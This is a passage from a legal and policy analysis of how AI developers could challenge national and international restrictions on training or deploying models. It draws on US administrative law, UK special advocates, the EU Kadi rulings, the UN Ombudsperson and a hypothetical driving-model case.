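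### Evidence the developer may not see

A developer can't correct a mistake it doesn't know about. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is the leading American case on how much the government must disclose when it relies on national security. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near restricted Navy airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviewed the purchase afterward, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects.

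The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that they could still hear a claim about unfair procedure. Ralls had a right to know about the proposed decision, see the unclassified evidence and reply before it lost its property. It had no right to see classified evidence, and the court did not decide whether the wind farms were a threat. The parties settled in 2015.

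In August 2026 the same court extended this protection to Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's public list of Chinese military companies. It held that the government must normally give a company notice and disclose unclassified evidence before listing it, unless the government can show a particular need for speed. But the court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered.

The Ralls rule would require an AI agency to disclose at least its unclassified test results, whereas the June order against Anthropic came with almost no facts. Some of the evidence behind that order may have been secret, but an agency rarely needs to hide test results from the developer whose model it tested. It has a better reason to protect an informant, an intelligence source or a rival company's data.

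British courts use special advocates for secret evidence like this. These are lawyers with security clearance who see the evidence and argue for the excluded person in closed hearings. Parliament introduced them for immigration cases in 1997 and extended their use to other civil cases in 2013. After seeing the evidence, an advocate generally can't discuss the case with the excluded person without permission. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), which concerned restrictions on terrorism suspects, the House of Lords held that the suspects must at least know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

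That would help a developer, but a lawyer alone could miss a technical error. If the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off had been secret, an advocate might have accepted it, though any engineer who had worked on the system would have recognised the mistake. An AI court should give the special advocate an independent engineer with clearance, and let the advocate ask the developer agreed questions, such as "Who can change the model after delivery?"

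### What happens while the case is pending

A developer can ask for interim relief, an order that suspends or softens the classification until the court decides. American judges weigh how likely the developer is to win, whether it will suffer harm that money can't repair, how that harm compares with the harm to the other side, and the public interest.

Two courts ruled in opposite ways within two weeks on whether to suspend the government's actions against Anthropic. On 26 March Lin suspended them, in a ruling that dismissed as "Orwellian" the idea that disagreement could make an American company a potential saboteur (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the D.C. Circuit weighed the "relatively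 contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war. The D.C. Circuit sped up the case, but still took 200 days from filing to judgment.

Lin's order was also narrow. It let the Pentagon stop using Claude and switch suppliers by any lawful means. When the government later asked her to delay the permanent injunction, she noted that it had complied with the first injunction for five months and had shown no resulting harm. Five months without demonstrated harm is fair evidence about a supplier's loyalty, but it would be much weaker evidence about a model that might cause a rare catastrophe.

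Developers who lose business during a case rarely recover their losses. The APA does not allow damages, so a developer who wants payment usually has to argue that the government has taken its property, which the Constitution requires the government to pay for. *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) makes that difficult for a temporary halt. A planning agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the water, and the Supreme Court rejected the landowners' argument that any ban on all use of their land, however short, was a taking.

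The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It told courts to weigh the cost to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action. It suggested that a moratorium longer than a year might deserve special scepticism, but did not make that a rule. An AI company would have a weaker claim than the landowners, because it could use its chips for permitted work or rent them to someone else.

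The statute creating a moratorium could provide compensation, for example by covering the rent on idle chips if a reviewer finds that the agency ignored evidence. The money should come from a general fund. If it came from the agency's own budget, officials would have a reason to approve risky projects to avoid paying compensation.

### Day 75 of the driving-model case

In the invented driving-model case, the company goes to court on day 75, five days after the agency's second refusal. The example assumes that an American agency applies the MIRI limits under a statute that allows ordinary review. The company can easily show standing because the agency refused the company's own application.

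The company has a good chance of winning, because the second refusal did not address its test results. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged agencies on the reasons they gave at the time of the decision, so the agency's lawyers could not defend the refusal by arguing for the first time in a legal brief that the pilot run was too small to prove much.

Even so, the judge would probably send the case back for a new decision rather than approve the run. The agency could then refuse again, citing the small pilot, much as Salazar issued a second moratorium. To be useful, the ruling should set a deadline and require the agency to specify what evidence would change its decision.

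The wait could cost the company more than the project. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 1,000 H100s cost $48,000 a day, and each extra dollar of hourly rent adds $24,000 a day. If the company has kept them idle since the first refusal on day 30, it will have spent about $2.2 million by day 75. Another 200 days, the time the D.C. Circuit took, would cost $9.6 million, while the planned 35-day run would cost $1.7 million. The company should cancel the reservation if it can, and a judge would give little weight to a loss it could have avoided.

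### Could interim relief cause the harm?

The main objection to interim relief is that it could allow what the moratorium is meant to prevent. A company that has to wait for a favorable ruling loses time and money, but wrongly granted interim relief could cause permanent harm.

Suppose an expedited hearing takes 30 days and would reveal any danger. Waiting costs the company $1.44 million in idle chips. If a leaked model would do $1 billion of harm, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of that harm is above about 1 in 700. But if the delay also led to ten more deaths on the roads, a loss US regulators would typically value at more than $100 million, the chance would have to be above about 1 in 10. The company would need good evidence that the delay would cause those deaths, since few models go straight from training into cars.

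This is a strong reason to refuse interim permission for large training runs, but a weaker one for products already in use. If courts never granted interim relief, an agency could ruin a small company with an unlawful decision, then withdraw the decision before the court ruled. Judges can also grant limited permission.

| Interim measure | What the developer gets | Remaining risk | Best suited to |
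|---|---|---|---|
| Full suspension | Everything it asked for | All the harm the agency fears | Clerical errors and low-hazard uses |
| Monitored operation | A working product, with logs and restricted users or functions | Monitors miss misuse, or a copy leaks | Existing products |
| Staged training | A small part of the run, then tests | New abilities appear later in training | Projects built on public models |
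| Expedited hearing | A faster decision, but no permission meanwhile | Both sides have less time to test | Large new training runs |

Monitored operation would have suited Mythos 5 in June 2026, because the government later let approved organisations use the model while other restrictions continued. For the driving model, the judge could combine the last two measures. The agency would have 14 days to decide whether to approve the one-day monitored run of 9 x 10^22 FLOP that a separate reviewer could have suggested. Both sides would then bring the results to a hearing by day 105. If the model had become more general, the agency could stop the project there.

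## Appealing a decision made by an international body

The company in the driving-model case can sue because the agency that refused its application is a national one. Under the MIRI draft treaty, the Coalition Technical Body would decide on exemptions, and probably no court could hear the company's appeal. National courts can rarely hear cases against international organisations, because treaties usually give those organisations legal immunity. A judge can review what the company's own government does to enforce an international decision, but a ruling against the government leaves that decision in place. Treaty procedures mostly deal with disputes between states, so a company normally can't use them.

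### Disputes under the MIRI draft

Under Article XI of the draft treaty, any member country may raise a concern about how another member is carrying out the treaty. The other country has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the first country can ask the United States and China, sitting as the Executive Council, to adjudicate.

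These deadlines are short because Article XI is meant to prevent conflict. Scher and colleagues allow five days for an explanation, half as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. They hope countries will wait for a ruling before sabotaging or attacking a suspicious data center, which Article XII permits as a last resort. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend action under Article XII. None of these remedies would give a developer permission to train a model. Article XI doesn't mention a court, whereas the Convention lets states take a dispute to the International Court of Justice if both agree.

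The Council would sometimes judge its own members. It needs consensus to act, and Article XI does not require a member to stand aside from a dispute about its own conduct, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

Each member's veto over the technical body could occasionally help a developer. If the agency classified a university's project as prohibited research, either government could cancel the classification, although the draft does not specify what status the project would then have. But if the agency refused an exemption, a veto could not grant it, because the underlying ban would still apply.

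### What a developer in a third country could do

Suppose the company in the hypothetical driving-model case is Brazilian, and the technical body has refused it a carve-out. The company has to ask Brazil's government to complain on its behalf, and the government may have more important business with Washington and Beijing. Even if Brazil agrees, the deadlines in Article XI apply only to complaints against another Party, and the technical body isn't a Party. If the agency had wanted to grant the carve-out and the United States had vetoed it, Brazil could demand an explanation within five days, but the United States would then help judge the complaint.

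Brazil could also recommend an amendment to the treaty or raise the matter at a review conference, which is held every three years. The Council would have to consider the amendment but would not have to adopt it. The Council may invite other countries to join its debates, but it chooses which ones. The agency's Research Controls division could not help, because it answers questions about research, not training runs.

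The company might sue Brazil's government for enforcing the refusal, but winning could leave it worse off than losing, because the run would still count under the treaty as an attempt to build superintelligence. Other countries could then claim a right to disable the data center by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by force. Brazil could leave the treaty only after 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up or disable all its large chip clusters. The company's most realistic option is to send the agency better test results, although the draft doesn't require the agency to look at them.

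### UN sanctions and the Kadi rulings

The United Nations has faced the same problem with its sanctions on people it links to terrorism. The Security Council requires every member state to freeze the assets of anyone on its ISIL (Islamic State) and al-Qaeda list. A committee of the Council's 15 members maintains the list. In the early years, a government proposed a name and the committee added it unless another member objected, usually within 48 hours. The person had no hearing. To get off the list, the person first had to persuade a government to take up the case, and then any of the 15 members could block the removal.

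In autumn 2001 the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and Al Barakaat, a foundation based in Sweden. The EU froze their assets under its own regulation, and they sued. In 2005 a lower EU court held that it had almost no power to review the regulation, because EU countries had to obey the Security Council.

The EU's highest court overturned that ruling in 2008. According to the European Court of Justice's press release, *The Court annuls the Council regulation freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's funds* (2008), the judges could review the EU regulation without questioning the UN resolution behind it. The EU did not have to warn Kadi in advance, since he could have moved his money, but it should have given him the reasons for the freeze as soon as possible afterwards. It also never told him the evidence against him. The judges annulled the freeze for both Kadi and Al Barakaat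 but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure, partly because the freeze might still prove justified.

The EU then sent Kadi a summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his reply and kept him on its list. In 2013 the court ruled against the EU again. Most of the reasons were specific enough for Kadi to answer, but the authorities had produced no evidence for them. The court required at least one reason to have a solid factual basis, and was willing to examine secret evidence itself. The UN had already removed Kadi from its own list in October 2012, almost 11 years after adding him.

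A court could treat an AI classification the same way, leaving the ban in force for a few months while the government got the test results from the international agency. This would put useful pressure on an agency that gave no reasons. But if the evidence never came, the judges would have to either enforce an unexplained ban or put their country in breach of the treaty. The EU could take that risk more easily with one man's bank accounts than a court could with a model that might be dangerous.

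### How the UN Ombudsperson works

The Security Council created the post of Ombudsperson in December 2009, after Kadi's first victory and other legal challenges had put the sanctions in doubt. The Ombudsperson reviews requests for removal from the ISIL and al-Qaeda list. Petitioners can apply directly, in any language and without a lawyer, according to the United Nations' *For Future Petitioners*.

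The Ombudsperson first asks governments for information, which took six months in each recent case. The Ombudsperson then spends two to four months in dialogue with the petitioner, normally interviewing them in person and discussing the allegations. Finally, the Ombudsperson writes a report recommending that the committee keep or remove the listing.

Since 2011, a removal recommended by the Ombudsperson has taken effect 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep the listing. Any member can also refer the case to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The sanctions stay in force while the Council decides. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the listing, it stays. According to a 2024 United Nations web page, the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

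The Ombudsperson's office had accepted 112 petitions by March 2025, according to its most recent detailed figures, in Malanjum's (2025) *Letter dated 28 March 2025 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President*. Of the 105 completed cases, 72 had succeeded. The success rate was 74% in the 88 cases completed by December 2021, based on figures from the United Nations (2021), but only 7 of the next 17 petitions succeeded. Perhaps the people with the strongest cases applied first, but the totals can't show whether they did.

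The process took more than a year in two cases from 2024. *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* (Malanjum, 2024) records that the committee removed Yassine Chekkouri from the list 14 months after receiving his petition. An unnamed petitioner waited a little over 13 months to learn that he would stay on it. If the driving-model company waited 14 months for an answer with its chips idle, it would spend about $20 million.

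The Ombudsperson depends on governments for evidence, but in the two 2024 cases, seven states never replied. The office has 22 standing arrangements for access to classified information, plus one for a single case. Since June 2024, petitioners have received the full report with only security-sensitive passages removed, instead of a summary.

Malanjum also complained that the office, which relies on the UN Secretariat for staff and money, still lacked full autonomy. The UN's cash shortage later delayed an interview in one case, which the committee had to extend by two months. In March 2025, Malanjum announced that he would resign that October. The office has no deputy, so a gap between Ombudspersons can leave its staff without protection from outside pressure.

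The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, and does not rule on whether the committee's original decision was correct. A person who was innocent all along can get off the list without any finding that the committee made a mistake. A body that hears appeals under an AI moratorium should rule on both questions, because an agency that used a faulty test on one model has probably used it on others.

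Some people get off the sanctions list more quickly because the Security Council removes them itself. It did this in 2025 for Syria's transitional president and interior minister, according to *ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*, from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board. Governments wanted to help Syria's economy recover, a reason few petitioners can offer.

### One objection or fifteen

The UN's rule lets a removal stand unless every member objects, while the MIRI draft lets either member of the Council block an exemption. The earlier invented example, in which independent reviewers would release 473 safe systems and four or five dangerous ones, can show how each rule affects mistakes. Suppose the reviewers can only recommend a release, and governments then vote. Suppose also that each government judges a system correctly 90% of the time, and that its errors are independent of everyone else's.

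| Voting rule | Safe systems released | Dangerous systems released, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 15 members, all must object to stop a release | 473 | 3.6 |
| 15 members, any one can block | 97 | Almost none |
| 2 members, both must object to stop a release | 468 | 0.9 |
| 2 members, either can block | 383 | 0.05 |

With 15 members, the UN's rule leaves nearly all the power with the reviewer, because all 15 governments would correctly object to a dangerous release only about a fifth of the time. Letting any member veto a release would block almost all the dangerous ones, but also four-fifths of the deserved ones. The choice of rule matters less with two members. A veto would stop 85 more safe releases than the UN's rule and prevent 0.8 dangerous ones, which is worthwhile if one dangerous release does at least as much harm as about 105 wrongful restrictions.

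Real governments don't make independent errors, and one may object to everything that helps a rival. If one of the two governments did this, no systems would be released under a veto, while about 425 safe systems and, on average, 0.45 dangerous ones would still be released under the UN's rule. This is a strong argument for using the UN's rule for ordinary products. For a large training run, where one mistake could be catastrophic, the veto is safer even if a government sometimes abuses it.

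The UN's referral power is a possible model for a compromise in intermediate cases. One government could suspend a release for up to 60 days by giving written reasons and proposing a test. The release would then go ahead unless the other government also objected.

### Three ways to review an AI body's decisions

An **independent reviewer** modelled on the Ombudsperson could take petitions directly from developers. The reviewer would see unpublished training methods and perhaps intelligence about secret data centers, and a leak could help someone evade the treaty. To limit that risk, the reviewer could work on the agency's premises under the same rules as the technical body's staff, whose access to the code and data for approved runs would be supervised and logged. The draft also requires the agency to give the United States and China everything it learns, so one more reader would add little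 risk.

The reviewer's independence would be harder to secure. The Executive Council can recall the head of the technical body, but it should not be able to recall the reviewer. The reviewer could work faster than the Ombudsperson, because most of the evidence would come from one agency instead of a dozen governments.

An **expert panel** would be better at finding technical errors. In the driving-model case, three engineers could decide whether a larger pilot had improved the model's programming, and leave the decision about acceptable risk to the Council. The worry is that giving more people access to a model makes it more likely that someone will copy it. But the panel could choose the tests and watch them run without having a copy of the model, because Article XIII already has the agency's officials test models in the agency's own facilities or in monitored ones.

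Choosing the engineers would be awkward, because many who have experience with large training runs have worked for American or Chinese companies. Under the draft's rule for surprise inspections, both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. The panel could be chosen in a similar way, with the developer's government and the agency each approving it.

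Under **state sponsorship**, the developer's government would bring the claim. International law has long allowed governments to do this for their citizens and companies, but generally leaves them free to refuse. Sponsorship would screen out weak claims. It could also reveal inspection methods to a government that wanted to hide a project of its own, and let powerful governments trade favours by supporting each other's companies. Letting only a few cleared lawyers see the case file would remove most of the first risk. Publishing the reasons for each decision would make such trades easier to spot, but would not prevent them.

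Sponsorship also fails anyone whose government is indifferent or hostile, as people on the UN list found before they could petition directly. Malanjum insists that petitions come from individuals, not their states. An AI body could give the developer's government 14 days to take up a claim, then let the developer go to the reviewer alone. The Brazilian company could then, for the first time, present its own test results to someone who had to answer.
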